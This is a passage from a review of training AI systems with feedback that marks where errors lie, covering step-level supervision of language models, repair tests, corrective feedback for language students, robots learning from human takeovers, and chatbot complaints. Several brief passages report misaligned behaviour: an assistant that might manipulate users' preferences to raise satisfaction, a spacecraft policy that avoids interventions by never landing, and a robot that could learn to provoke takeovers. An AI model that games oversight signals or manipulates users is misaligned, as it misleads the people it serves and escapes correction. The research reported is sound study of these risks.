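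These problems are an extreme case, because the researchers chose them after the model had repeatedly failed to solve them. The steps before the first error may also have committed the model to an approach it couldn't complete, even though each step was valid. The result shows that a correct location alone may not be enough on the hardest problems, but not that marks are useless on problems the model sometimes solves.

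InT also improved the trained model, adding about two points to the gain from reinforcement learning alone. On IMO-AnswerBench, a test of only 40 olympiad-level problems, the model scored 25.6% with InT and 23.5% with reinforcement learning alone. The paper's headline gain of nearly 14 points is relative to the untrained model, which scored 11.7%.

InT leads reinforcement learning alone by 5.5 points in the paper's average over several benchmarks, but that average includes performance on the training problems. On just the four test sets, InT averaged 34.9% and reinforcement learning alone 32.0%. Fine-tuning on the complete reference solutions before reinforcement learning gave only 21.2%, below the untrained model's 25.1%. InT's short corrections may have worked better because they left most of the training text in the model's own words.

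*CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) supervises reasoning from the first wrong step in three tasks where the reasoning matters as much as the conclusion: diagnosing faults in air-handling equipment, diagnosing respiratory illness and judging insider-trading cases. A large teacher model, which has the correct conclusion and a set of rules for the field, such as how a fault spreads through the equipment, trains a student model with eight billion parameters.

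The student first learns to copy solutions that the teacher has written and checked. It then writes its own, moving from evidence to mechanism to conclusion, and the teacher labels each step as verified, violated or unresolved. If all the steps before the first violation are verified, training keeps them and works on the rest. The student copies endings that the teacher has repaired, then tries its own and receives rewards for repairing the error, avoiding new ones and reaching the right conclusion. It also sees which rule it broke. The student therefore receives corrections and critiques as well as the locations of its errors.

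These are the averages over the three fields:

| Training method | Every step correct | Right conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 37.6% |
| Copying the teacher's solutions | 52.6% | 68.2% |
| Rewarding only the conclusion | 48.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying the teacher's corrections of the student's whole solutions | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| The same rewards as *CausalOPD*, applied to whole solutions | 64.4% | 77.1% |
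| *CausalOPD* | 83.2% | 88.6% |

Further comparisons help separate the effect of locating the error from that of the other help the student received. Starting repairs at a random step recovered only 41% of the 18.7-point gain over training on whole solutions, so choosing the right step accounted for about 11 points. Leaving out the stage in which the student copied repaired endings reduced the gain by only 5.9 points. Much of the benefit therefore remained when the student had to find its own repairs, although it had already learned from the teacher's full solutions and was still told which rule it had broken.

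The marks also had to be accurate and recent. The share of fully correct solutions fell to 60.7% when the teacher relied on its own judgement instead of the rules, and to 74.2% when training kept using first-round errors instead of collecting new ones from the improving student. The second drop agrees with the theoretical result that a checker should learn from the current system's attempts.

### Learning to locate errors from verdicts

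Uesato and colleagues found that a checker can learn something about individual steps from final answers alone. Fan and colleagues developed this into a training method. A model reads someone else's solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as right or wrong, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward for a correct verdict, regardless of what it wrote about the steps. Because examining the steps helps the model reach the right verdict, training should also make it better at finding errors.

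Training on 3,200 solutions with known outcomes improved two versions of a four-billion-parameter model on ProcessBench, where the checker must identify the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. One version's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7 and the other's from 60.3 to 85.2. A checker built on the first version's base model, but trained on labels from sampled completions, scored 61.7. Two earlier methods that learn step scores from outcomes, but don't have the model write out its reasoning before it judges, reached at most 45.3 on that base model, even with 197,000 solutions.

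Fan and colleagues also give a lower limit on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known

Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the model can't tell which at first sight, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. If its final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is about 0.47 bits. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the last term is zero, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

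This doesn't prove that the model can locate the error, because knowing that at least one step is wrong adds nothing to the verdict that the solution is wrong. The evidence that the model learned to find errors therefore comes from the ProcessBench scores.

The formula suggests that the method should work less well for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. In mathematics, a solution whose steps are all right nearly always has the right answer, but an agent can take a wrong step and still succeed, or act sensibly and fail, which makes the last term larger.

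The gains on agent tasks were smaller. The share of first errors correctly located rose from 42.5% to 45.0% for one model, from 43.7% to 49.1% for another and from 41.5% to 46.0% for a third. The third model gained 17.2 points on one set of tasks but lost 3.2 on another.

### What human marks can still add

Where a program can check the answer, a model can now produce the marks with almost no human time. Human marks might still be worth having, because half of the restarts that Samanta and colleagues examined came too late, and the later restarts were less successful. Their method could use marks from any source. A training run that uses 400 problems twice needs at most 800 marks, about half the number of solutions that Uesato and colleagues had annotated. People would have to place the marks during training, because each failed attempt comes from the current model. None of these studies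 tested human marks used this way.

People who mark each step can also detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the model rewarded only for its final answers got 70.5% of them right, but every step was correct in only 48.1% of its solutions. Such errors matter whenever someone relies on the reasoning, as a student does with a worked solution or a doctor with a diagnosis.

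In fields where a program can't check the outcome, or can't check it soon enough, self-located restarts need another source of verdicts. Fan and colleagues' method needs only a few thousand verdicts, which people could supply. But a mathematical proof has no final number to compare, so a person usually has to read the steps to reach a verdict. Someone who rejects a proof for a good reason has normally already found an error, so marking it takes little extra effort.

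Even here, software can supply some of the labels that people would otherwise provide. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to label steps, then trains a checker for proofs written in ordinary language. This could cover much of mathematics, but most fields have no equivalent of Lean. *BioPRM* (2026) extends step checking to biological protocols, the written instructions for laboratory work, where testing the outcome may mean running the experiment. People with relevant knowledge are still an obvious source of labels for work like this.

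Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and step feedback otherwise. They also point out that judging steps takes more understanding than judging outcomes. For example, anyone can compare two chips by size and power consumption, but judging each decision in a chip's layout takes an expert. Even the annotators in the two early comparisons had the correct answers to help them.

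Another argument for step feedback concerns safety rather than accuracy. If developers train an assistant to maximise users' overall satisfaction, it may learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead judge each action on its merits, a later change in their preferences doesn't affect the reward for the action that caused it, so training gives the assistant no reason to manipulate them. Uesato and colleagues present this as a theoretical advantage but did not test it. Step feedback also requires people who can judge an action before seeing its results, which non-experts often can't do.

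## Whether a learner can repair an error it is shown

The result of a training experiment depends on both how informative the marks are and how well the training method uses them. A repair test leaves out the training. Someone marks the error, and the learner tries again immediately, knowing nothing new except where the error is. In the algebra example, the learner is told that line 3 is wrong and passes if it then writes "+ 6".

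### Going back to the marked step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, ran an early test of this kind on PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model of that time. They chose five tasks in which mistakes are easy to recognise:

- sorting words alphabetically
- keeping track of objects as they change places
- working out an order from clues
- arithmetic with several operations
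- closing a series of open brackets in the right order

People without special expertise marked the first wrong step in the model's solutions to the first four tasks, and a program did most of the marking for the brackets. The resulting collection, BIG-Bench Mistake, has 2,186 solutions. The repair then went as follows:

1. A program kept everything before the marked step and deleted the rest.
2. The model wrote that step again, with more randomness than the first time.
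3. If the new step was identical to the old one, the program asked for another, up to a limit of eight.
4. The model finished the solution from the new step.

The program used the mark to decide where to cut the solution and which step to reject, but never told the model that it had made a mistake. This resembles crossing off one option in the hidden chain, except that the model got only one new attempt.

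For comparison, Tyen and colleagues also restarted solutions at randomly chosen steps:

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Order from clues | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
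| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

The model fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers when given the true location of the error as when given a random one. The advantage was largest on the bracket task, where solutions averaged 24.5 steps and a random location was rarely the right one. Even with the true location, more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong, so the paper's title somewhat overstates the model's ability to correct them.

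The random control is also weaker than it looks, because the random choice could be "no mistake", in which case the program left the wrong answer unchanged. There was also no condition in which the model started again after being told only that its answer was wrong. The experiment therefore shows that a true location is better than a random one, but not how much the true location adds to outcome feedback.

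### Spoiling answers that were already right

In one of the word-sorting solutions, the fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but the final answer listed all four words in the correct order. Rewriting a solution like this from the mistake onwards could make its correct answer wrong.

How much this matters depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking task the method would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. By the same arithmetic, the method stops helping once the model is right about 87% of the time on that task, or 68% on word sorting. These figures are rough because most tasks had only 45 answers that were right to begin with, and the 11.1% loss on word sorting is just five answers.

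A marker who also knew which final answers were right could avoid this harm by leaving those solutions alone, but any faulty reasoning in them would remain.

Tyen and colleagues then simulated imperfect markers by replacing some of the true error locations with false ones. For most tasks, the share of wrong answers fixed was larger than the share of right answers spoiled once 60–70% of the marks were accurate. That accuracy is the minimum for a net gain only if half of the model's answers are right at the start, and a model that is usually wrong can gain from much less accurate marks. In the random control, the share fixed was already larger than the share spoiled on three of the five tasks.

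### Marked words in a translation

In a second kind of test, the model is given the marks and has to use them to revise the text. For *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024) hired three professional translators to mark wrong words in German translations of software documentation. Llama 13B, a fairly small language model, had produced the translations. It then revised 490 of them, once with the marks and once with only a general instruction to correct the text. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, revised the same translations.

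| | Llama 13B, no marks | Llama 13B, with marks | GPT-3.5, no marks | GPT-3.5, with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked words changed | 7.3% | 14.8% | 76.7% | 78.4% |
| Unmarked words changed | 1.8% | 3.6% | 15.9% | 13.9% |
| BLEU (28.9 before revision) | 29.8 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 39.3 |

When the errors were marked, Llama changed twice as many of the wrong words and twice as many of the other words. With or without marks, a wrong word was about four times as likely to be changed as any other word. The marks seem to have made Llama edit more, but not more selectively, and it still left about 85% of the marked words unchanged.

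Llama's edits were often good. Three of the researchers judged the 100 sentences with the most changes to marked words, and found the repair correct 67% of the time with marks and 32% without. The 32% figure counts errors Llama left unchanged as failures, along with those it repaired wrongly, so part of the difference is again that Llama edits more when errors are marked. The 67% also doesn't apply to marked errors in general, because these sentences were the ones with the most edits.

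GPT-3.5 gained little from having the errors marked because it could already find most of them. It was also correcting a weaker model's work. When it translated the same sentences from scratch, it scored 38.6 BLEU, almost ten points above the translations it was revising. The clearest effect of the marks was that it changed fewer words that were already acceptable.

Every prompt included five similar sentences with their correct translations, so neither model had to find the remedy entirely alone. For example, Llama had translated "environment variable" as "Umweltvariable", which uses the German word for the natural environment. It changed this to the correct "Umgebungsvariable" when the prompt included a worked example containing that word. Berger and colleagues did not test marks without examples, so their result combines the effects of locating errors and showing how to fix similar ones.

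### Letting the model find the step

The training method that restarts from a self-located error has a version that requires no training. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tell a model only that its final answer is wrong. The model then locates the first wrong step and restarts from there, for up to ten rounds. If models can do this well, having a person mark where the error is adds little to telling the model that its answer is wrong.

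The model is prompted to write its solution with one observation, calculation or deduction per paragraph. A program stops the model at each paragraph break and numbers the paragraph as one "thought". To point to an error, the model only has to give the thought's number. In the comparison condition, the model receives the same solution as continuous text and has to quote the faulty passage word for word.

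Samanta and colleagues judged the chosen locations against the majority answer of three Claude models, or the middle answer if no two agreed. All three agreed on 68% of solutions. By this standard, the eight models tested kept an error-free opening in 36–90% of cases with numbered thoughts and 17–67% with quotations, and larger models did better.

Much of this difference arises because numbering the steps makes an error much easier to report, though only slightly easier to find. About 27% of the quotations were unusable, usually because they didn't match the text, compared with 0.8% of the numbers. When both methods gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters went past the first error 25% of the time with numbers and 30% with quotations. Smaller models showed no clear difference.

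Restarts from an error-free opening reached the right answer 2.7 times as often as restarts that kept the error. In one problem, about the distance between two parallel lines, the model made a mistake in step 3 but located it in step 4, so its second attempt kept the mistake and gave another wrong answer. It then located the mistake in step 3, changed its approach and got the right answer. The factor of 2.7 may overstate the benefit of locating an error correctly, since a model is probably better at finding its errors on problems that it is close to solving.

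Three of the six test sets were multiple choice, where a model that hears "wrong" often enough can find the answer by elimination. The other three contained 240 competition mathematics problems with no options to eliminate. Pooling these gives the following accuracies for four of the models:

| Model | First attempt | Majority vote of ten attempts | Restart at a quoted passage | Restart at a numbered thought |
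|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 15.8% | 24.2% | 25.4% | 37.5% |
| LLaMA 70B | 50.4% | 62.1% | 67.5% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 32B | 46.3% | 55.8% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54.2% | 62.1% | 71.3% | 77.1% |

The majority vote isn't a fair comparison, because it didn't use an answer key, while the restarts could stop as soon as an answer matched the key. A better control would have given the model ten fresh attempts, checked against the same key. Without that control, we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from keeping the correct opening and how much from having more tries. No model was given the true location of the error either, so we don't know how much the misplaced restarts hurt the results.

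### Adding the reason to the location

In the tests above, the model that rewrites a step receives no description of what was wrong with it. Samanta and colleagues also tried providing one, in a version with no answer key. The model first writes questions that check its own solution, answers each one without looking at the solution, and judges whether the solution is correct. If it judges the solution wrong, it looks for the first wrong step. It can then write the new continuation with or without its notes on what went wrong.

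The written diagnoses raised the gain in accuracy from 12.0 to 22.2 points for GPT-OSS 120B, from 8.1 to 15.9 points for GPT-OSS 20B, and from 1.5 to 3.7 points for Qwen 32B. For LLaMA 3B, they turned a gain of 3.1 points into a small loss. A written diagnosis seems to help only a model that can produce a sound one and use it.

This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the reason from that of the location, because the model also used its notes to choose where to restart. The notes may also have helped the GPT-OSS models by making up for some of the private reasoning that these models normally do before answering, which Samanta and colleagues had switched off.

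Where the model restarted mattered less when it had a good diagnosis. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its solution and then rewrites it from the beginning. For the two GPT-OSS models, restarting at the located error with notes was only 1.1 and 2.4 points better than Self-Refine, and both differences could be due to chance. The advantage was clearer for LLaMA 70B and Qwen 32B, at 3.7 points each.

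These are not the strongest models of 2026, and Samanta and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. A stronger model may need marks less, because it finds more of the errors itself, as GPT-3.5 did with Llama's translations.

### Students revising underlined errors

For decades, language teachers have compared marking students' errors with correcting them. They call corrections "direct" feedback and marks "indirect" feedback, and some marks include a code for the type of error. Unlike a model in a repair test, a student may remember the exercise afterwards, so the better studies measure both how well students revise the marked text and how accurately they write their next text.

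Students can usually repair at least some of the errors a teacher underlines. In 1990, Fathman and Whalley had 72 college students of English write a story based on eight pictures and rewrite it a few days later. Students whose teachers had underlined their grammar errors, without correction or comment, improved their grammar more than those who received no grammar feedback. In 2001, Ferris and Roberts compared plain underlining with underlining plus codes and found no difference.

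*Effects of direct and indirect comprehensive corrective feedback on non-grammatical accuracy* (Karim, 2024) compared underlining errors with correcting them among 53 adults learning English in Canada. The students wrote three stories over three weeks and revised each one. Before revising, one group saw the right forms written above their errors, another saw only underlines, a third saw underlines with clues about the language, and a fourth received no feedback. To prevent copying, Karim took the corrected pages away after ten minutes, before the students began to revise.

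For spelling, punctuation, capital letters and word choice, the group given corrections and the group given only underlines both revised significantly better. The group given underlines and clues did not, although it had more information than the group given only underlines. With only 12 to 14 students in each group, this result could easily be due to chance. But extra information can make feedback harder to use. *The Interaction Between Grammatical Knowledge and Explicitness in L2 Written Corrective Feedback* (Brown, 2017) cites earlier research in which students struggled with indirect feedback because they didn't know the grammatical terms it used.

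### What carries over to new writing

A successful revision doesn't prove that the student has learned anything. Šekrst and Kovačić (2026), in *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind*, point out that an immediate repair may be mechanical repetition. The risk is greater with supplied corrections, which students can copy. When an error is only underlined, they at least have to produce the right form themselves.

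In Karim's trial, none of the groups improved their spelling, punctuation or word choice in new stories. Grammar, which Karim reported separately, improved briefly in new writing among learners who were given corrections, but not among those whose errors were only underlined.

Van Beuningen, De Jong and colleagues (2019) found more lasting effects in a larger trial, described in *The effectiveness of comprehensive corrective feedback in improving L2 written accuracy*. The participants were 268 secondary-school pupils in the Netherlands, most of whom had grown up in multilingual families. They wrote about a biology topic in the first week. In the second, one group revised with corrections, one with coded marks and one without feedback, while a fourth wrote a new text instead. All the pupils wrote new texts in weeks 3 and 6.

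The group that revised without feedback is a useful control, like the blind revisions in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment on summaries. Both feedback groups did better than this group and the group that had only practised, and the benefit lasted in new writing at both later tests. According to the summary by Van Beuningen and colleagues, the coded marks had produced the larger gains by week 6.

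However, the most effective feedback depended on the kind of error. The original report, *Evidence on the effectiveness of comprehensive error correction in second language writing* (2012), states that only supplied corrections improved grammar in new writing, while coded marks helped most with other errors, such as poor word choice. The codes gave the type of error as well as its place, so the second result may not hold for feedback that gives only the location.

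Meta-analyses don't settle whether corrections or marks work better. Brown describes a 2015 meta-analysis by Kang and Han that found a moderate overall benefit from feedback. The benefit was larger for corrections than for marks, but the difference was not statistically significant. Karim summarises a 2023 meta-analysis of 52 studies that found corrections with an explanation most effective, but the common kinds of feedback almost equally effective. The average student therefore seems to lose little by receiving marks instead of corrections. However, most of these students had already had some teaching in the language, and many of the marks came with codes.

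### How close the learner must already be

In the theory of learned checkers, filtering works only if the generator has some chance of proposing a correct step. A repair test likewise requires that the learner have some chance of getting the step right, even if it usually gets it wrong.

The tests on language models fit this condition. PaLM 2 fixed 18–44% of its wrong answers after a single retry, so on those problems it could write a working step once its first choice was removed. In contrast, restarting just before the error didn't help on the olympiad problems that Yang and colleagues selected.

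These results don't show how the value of a mark changes between the two extremes. A direct test would measure how often the model writes the right step when it starts from the correct opening, then compare marks with corrections at each success rate. Neither Tyen and colleagues nor Berger and colleagues sorted their errors this way.

Judging by the results on different kinds of error, whether students can repair a marked error also seems to depend on what they already know. When a teacher marks a badly chosen word, a pupil may know a better one or be able to look it up, but marking a grammatical error doesn't enable a pupil to apply a rule they have never learned. That would explain why only corrections improved grammar in the Dutch trial.

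Many teachers do almost the opposite. Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, report figures from an earlier study by Ferris, Hyland and Hyland. Teachers supplied the correction for 65.3% of errors that don't follow a general rule, such as an unidiomatic phrase, but for only 36.7% of errors that do. They reasoned that students can use a rule to work out the answer but have no way to deduce an idiom. Under both views, marking an error without correcting it works when the learner can find the answer. The views differ on which errors learners can correct this way, which probably depends on what a particular student has already learned.

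Brown tested this assumption with 127 university students, who took a grammar test and then received five rounds of feedback on six types of grammatical error. Corrections improved their later writing by 0.28 standard deviations, and coded marks improved it by 0.43. If marks suit students who nearly know the answer, the students who scored highest on the test should have gained the most from them.

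Brown found no clear relationship between grammatical knowledge and improvement. When Brown compared only the top and bottom quarters of the students, corrections seemed to work better for those who already knew the grammar. Perhaps learners need some knowledge of a rule to see how a correction relates to it. This was an extra analysis of small groups, so the evidence is weak, but it doesn't support the idea that marks are for knowledgeable learners and corrections for everyone else.

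People who can't yet do a task may still be able to repair their work if they get more help than a mark. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) recruited 400 adults who had just failed to write an equation for a rectangular fence with one open side. The adults then practised on three similar problems. After a wrong answer, some saw the correct equation, with or without an explanation. Others talked to an AI tutor that withheld the answer and asked a series of smaller questions.

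With the tutor's help, people repaired 64% of their errors themselves. On later questions similar to the practice problems, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read an explanation, although their sessions took almost twice as long. Explanations written for a person's particular mistake worked no better than general ones, and neither kind was reliably better than seeing only the correct equation.

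This suggests that even beginners can benefit more from repairing an error than from reading about the repair. But a tutor led the beginners through each step, and about a third of their errors still went unrepaired. The tutor also had the correct equation and an explanation of it, which a non-expert who can only point to the error would not have.

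## Signals from people who only stop, reject or complain

In most of the studies so far, someone examined finished work to find its errors. People also react to AI systems while using them. They grab a robot's arm before it knocks something over, or tell a chatbot "that's not what I asked". These reactions require no paid annotators, but they locate errors much less precisely than a highlighted word or flagged step. Grabbing the arm marks a moment and a complaint marks a turn in the conversation, but the error may have come earlier.

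### Penalising the action before a takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use takeovers as the only reward for training a robot. RLIF stands for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback. The robot acts according to a policy, a learned rule that chooses its next action from what it observes. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot attempts the task while a person watches.
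2. The person can take over at any moment, steer for a few steps and hand back control.
3. The action just before each takeover gets a reward of −1. Every other action, including the person's own, gets 0.
4. All of this goes into a growing dataset, and reinforcement learning on that dataset changes the policy so that takeovers become rarer.

The usual alternative is to imitate the person. In DAgger, an expert says what they would have done in the situations the robot reached, and the robot learns to copy that. In HG-DAgger, the robot copies what the person does after taking over. Both methods need someone who acts well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake at the last moment, but one trained to avoid takeovers can learn to stay out of such situations.

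The penalty can lower the value of earlier actions because reinforcement learning values an action by all the rewards that follow it. The real robot in this study chose ten actions a second, and each step of delay reduced a reward's weight by 1%. An action that always leads to a takeover one second later has a value of about −0.9. This allows for some delay between a fault and the takeover, but the robot also has to try other actions to learn which ones avoid a takeover.

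In simulations, Luo and colleagues varied how well the intervener could do the task. The simulated intervener had one policy for acting and a separate way of judging actions. It took over with a probability of 95% when it judged its own action clearly better than the robot's, and 5% otherwise. The robot had to turn a pen in its hand, walk on two legs or hop. Pen scores are success rates, and the others are on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert:

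| Task | Intervener's own level | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With a weak intervener, imitation did badly, while RLIF's score fell by about a quarter on the pen task and very little on the other two. Imitation outscored RLIF only when the intervener was strong and in control most of the time. On the walking task, for example, HG-DAgger scored 113 with a strong intervener in control about 85% of the time.

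However, RLIF still needs people who can tell when the task is going wrong, even if they perform it badly themselves. Even the weak interveners in this table were good judges of that. When Luo and colleagues made the weakest intervener on the walking task a worse judge, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67, and with a very poor judge it fell to 34.

In simulation, RLIF's robots also started with 10 or 50 recorded expert runs, none of which contained a penalty. These runs probably explain why RLIF could still score 75 or more on hopping when the takeovers were random and gave no information about errors.

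On a real robot arm with a human operator, RLIF started from five mediocre recorded attempts. In about 20 minutes, it learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding in all 20 test trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

### What the guarantee covers

Luo and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse the learned policy can be than the best possible one:

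loss ≤ min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_act) + δε / (1 − γ)

V\* is the value of the best policy, V_judge is the value of the policy the person judges by, and V_act is the value of the policy the person can carry out. The person tolerates actions up to δ worse than their standard. ε measures how often the learned policy chooses differently from the person's two policies, and γ is the factor that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. The limit for DAgger is the same except that it contains only V\* − V_act, because imitation provides no information about the standard the person judges by.

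Suppose the best policy is worth 100, the person judges by a standard worth 95, and their own attempts are worth 40. If δ is 0.05, ε is 0.2 and γ is 0.99, the last term is 1. The loss is then at most 6 for RLIF and 61 for DAgger.

But the proof also assumes that the person's own actions would never trigger a takeover, so their attempts can fall short of their standard by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 5 points here rather than 55. The theorem therefore doesn't really cover someone who judges well and acts badly, and the evidence for that case comes from the experiments.

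### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

A robot can learn to avoid interventions without learning to do its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated spacecraft to land under a supervisor that stopped it whenever it came down too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the craft learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

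Their remedy, RIFT, starts from a policy already partly trained on the task, usually by copying demonstrations. It penalises both takeovers and departures from that earlier policy, so the policy changes only as much as needed. In these tests the supervisor could only stop the attempt and never showed a better action, so the signal closely resembles feedback that only locates errors.

Pronovost and colleagues also delayed the stop by a fixed number of steps after the fault:

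| Delay in steps | Successful landings with RLIF | Successful landings with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |

RIFT landed 95% of the time even when the supervisor missed 99% of faults. False alarms did more harm because they ended attempts early, but RIFT still landed 92% of the time when each attempt had an 80% chance of a false alarm.

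These results depend on the earlier policy. When Pronovost and colleagues gave RIFT a policy that had learned only from takeovers and landed about half the time, RIFT barely improved it. A robot can learn from a stop signal which behaviour to drop, but it has to learn what the task is from something else. All the supervisors in this study were programs, so it is unclear how well the method handles the timing of real people's signals.

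### When people actually step in

RLIF's simulations assume that people react to a single bad action. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. Just before a takeover, the robot's latest action was about as good as its actions at other times, but over a longer stretch the robot had stopped making progress or had been losing ground. Penalising the last action therefore often blames an action that was no worse than the others.

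Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated person who steps in when progress stalls, and used it to rank six learning algorithms. The ranking exactly matched the one from real users. Rankings based on reactions to single bad actions agreed less well with the real users' ranking.

Their own method gives a bonus to the actions people take after stepping in, and never penalises the robot. The bonus encourages the robot to try those actions without forcing it to keep copying them. It must not spread to the actions before the takeover, or the robot would learn to provoke takeovers. The method raised success rates by 10–50% over competing methods, but it relies on people's corrections as well as the timing of their takeovers.

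People's timing is also inconsistent. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks shifted by over a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one operator's marks shifted by more than 3.3 seconds, or over 30 actions at ten actions a second.

Zhang and colleagues respond by having the robot estimate the range of outcomes an action could have, instead of just the average, and prefer actions whose bad outcomes are mild. On a box-arranging task, where people chose when to intervene and a trained policy supplied the corrections, the robot succeeded 94% of the time, far more often than with RLIF. RLIF also did poorly at plugging in a USB stick, probably because the operator couldn't see the plug well enough to react in time. But the robot also received a reward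 for completing the task, so these tests don't show that better handling of takeovers is enough on its own.

Other recent papers also combine takeovers with additional signals. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) balances imitation against reinforcement learning. In one test, its robot reached a steady 100% success rate after an hour, while HG-DAgger fell to 40% as the operator's poor corrections accumulated. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a learned agent decides when most interventions happen, and a person remains as a safety backstop.

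### What the timing says about the goal

So far, the robot has used the moment of a takeover only to learn that something was wrong, but it can also use it to guess what the person wanted. If someone grabs a robot arm as soon as it turns away from the blue hole and toward the red one, a good guess is that the person wanted the blue hole.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this on data from 120 people who watched a robot arm put shapes into matching holes. The arm was sometimes heading for the wrong hole or slightly off target, and people could push it at any time. The study recorded 3,585 of these corrections. The participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following a fixed plan.

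The researchers trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the arm's path and the true goal. They then used the model to infer the goal from when the person stepped in. For each possible goal, they calculated how likely a person with that goal would have been to step in at that moment, and they gave more weight to the goals that made this timing likely. They combined the timing with where the person grabbed the arm and which way they first pushed it.

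Adding the timing to the grab and push improved estimates of the goal for corrections made in the first 90% of the arm's path. When the data also included later corrections, adding the timing made the estimates worse. Once a person had finished moving the arm, timing did not improve the estimates, because people usually let go very close to the goal.

Timing therefore helps only for a short while, and only when the correction comes early enough. Many participants waited until the robot had almost finished. Their reasons for stepping in also varied. In earlier work with the same participants, Wang and colleagues found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. An early takeover may therefore reflect the person's expectations as much as the robot's mistake.

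### A bare "no" and a fuller correction

A spoken "no" needs even less effort than a takeover. In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, Appelgren and Lascarides (2023) compared "no" with corrections that give more information. Their example is wiping a table, which takes force for marker pen but gentleness for almonds. They tested a simplified version in which an agent saw a coloured shape and chose the speed, energy and direction of a movement. Hidden rules determined the right choice, such as moving gently for red squares.

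A simulated teacher, who was always truthful, answered "yes", "no, do it gently" or "no, when you see red squares do it gently". One agent used only the "yes" or "no" and ignored the rest. In this study, regret is the number of situations, out of 100, in which the agent made a mistake and the teacher corrected it. These are averages over five trials:

| What the agent learned from | Regret when the teacher stated half the rules only in part | Regret when the teacher stated every rule in full |
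|---|---|---|
| Nothing, acting at random | 31 | 16 |
| "Yes" and "no" only | 16 | 10 |
| Corrections, ignoring "yes" | 13 | 7 |
| Corrections and "yes" | 11 | 5 |

Yes/no feedback prevented 15 of the 20 mistakes that full feedback prevented in the first experiment, and 6 of 11 in the second. By the end, the agent with full feedback made almost no mistakes, while the yes/no agent still made some. From a "no", the agent could learn that its movement was wrong, but not whether the problem was speed, energy or direction.

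The comparison probably understates how useful "no" is. The yes/no agent was also a simpler learner, which treated each shape it had seen as a separate case and didn't generalise across shades of red. An agent that generalised better might have gained more from the same answers. Approval is also useful in its own right, since ignoring "yes" led to two extra mistakes in each experiment (bottom two rows).

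### Complaints in conversations with chatbots

Chatbot users complain without being asked, and a chatbot can often infer from their words what went wrong. But if its next answer is better, some of the improvement may come just from trying again, as it did with the summaries in Scheurer and colleagues' experiment.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured what feedback adds by having models revise each answer once with it and once without. For the first of two datasets, a model made four faulty versions of each of 500 good answers, mostly through small changes such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a vital detail. In one case, a command to delete inactive users became a command to delete all users. The same model wrote feedback on each fault at three levels of detail. The second dataset contained 1,000 complaints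 from real conversations.

These are the shares of inserted faults that the revisions fixed, as judged by a stronger model:

| What the revising model learned | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

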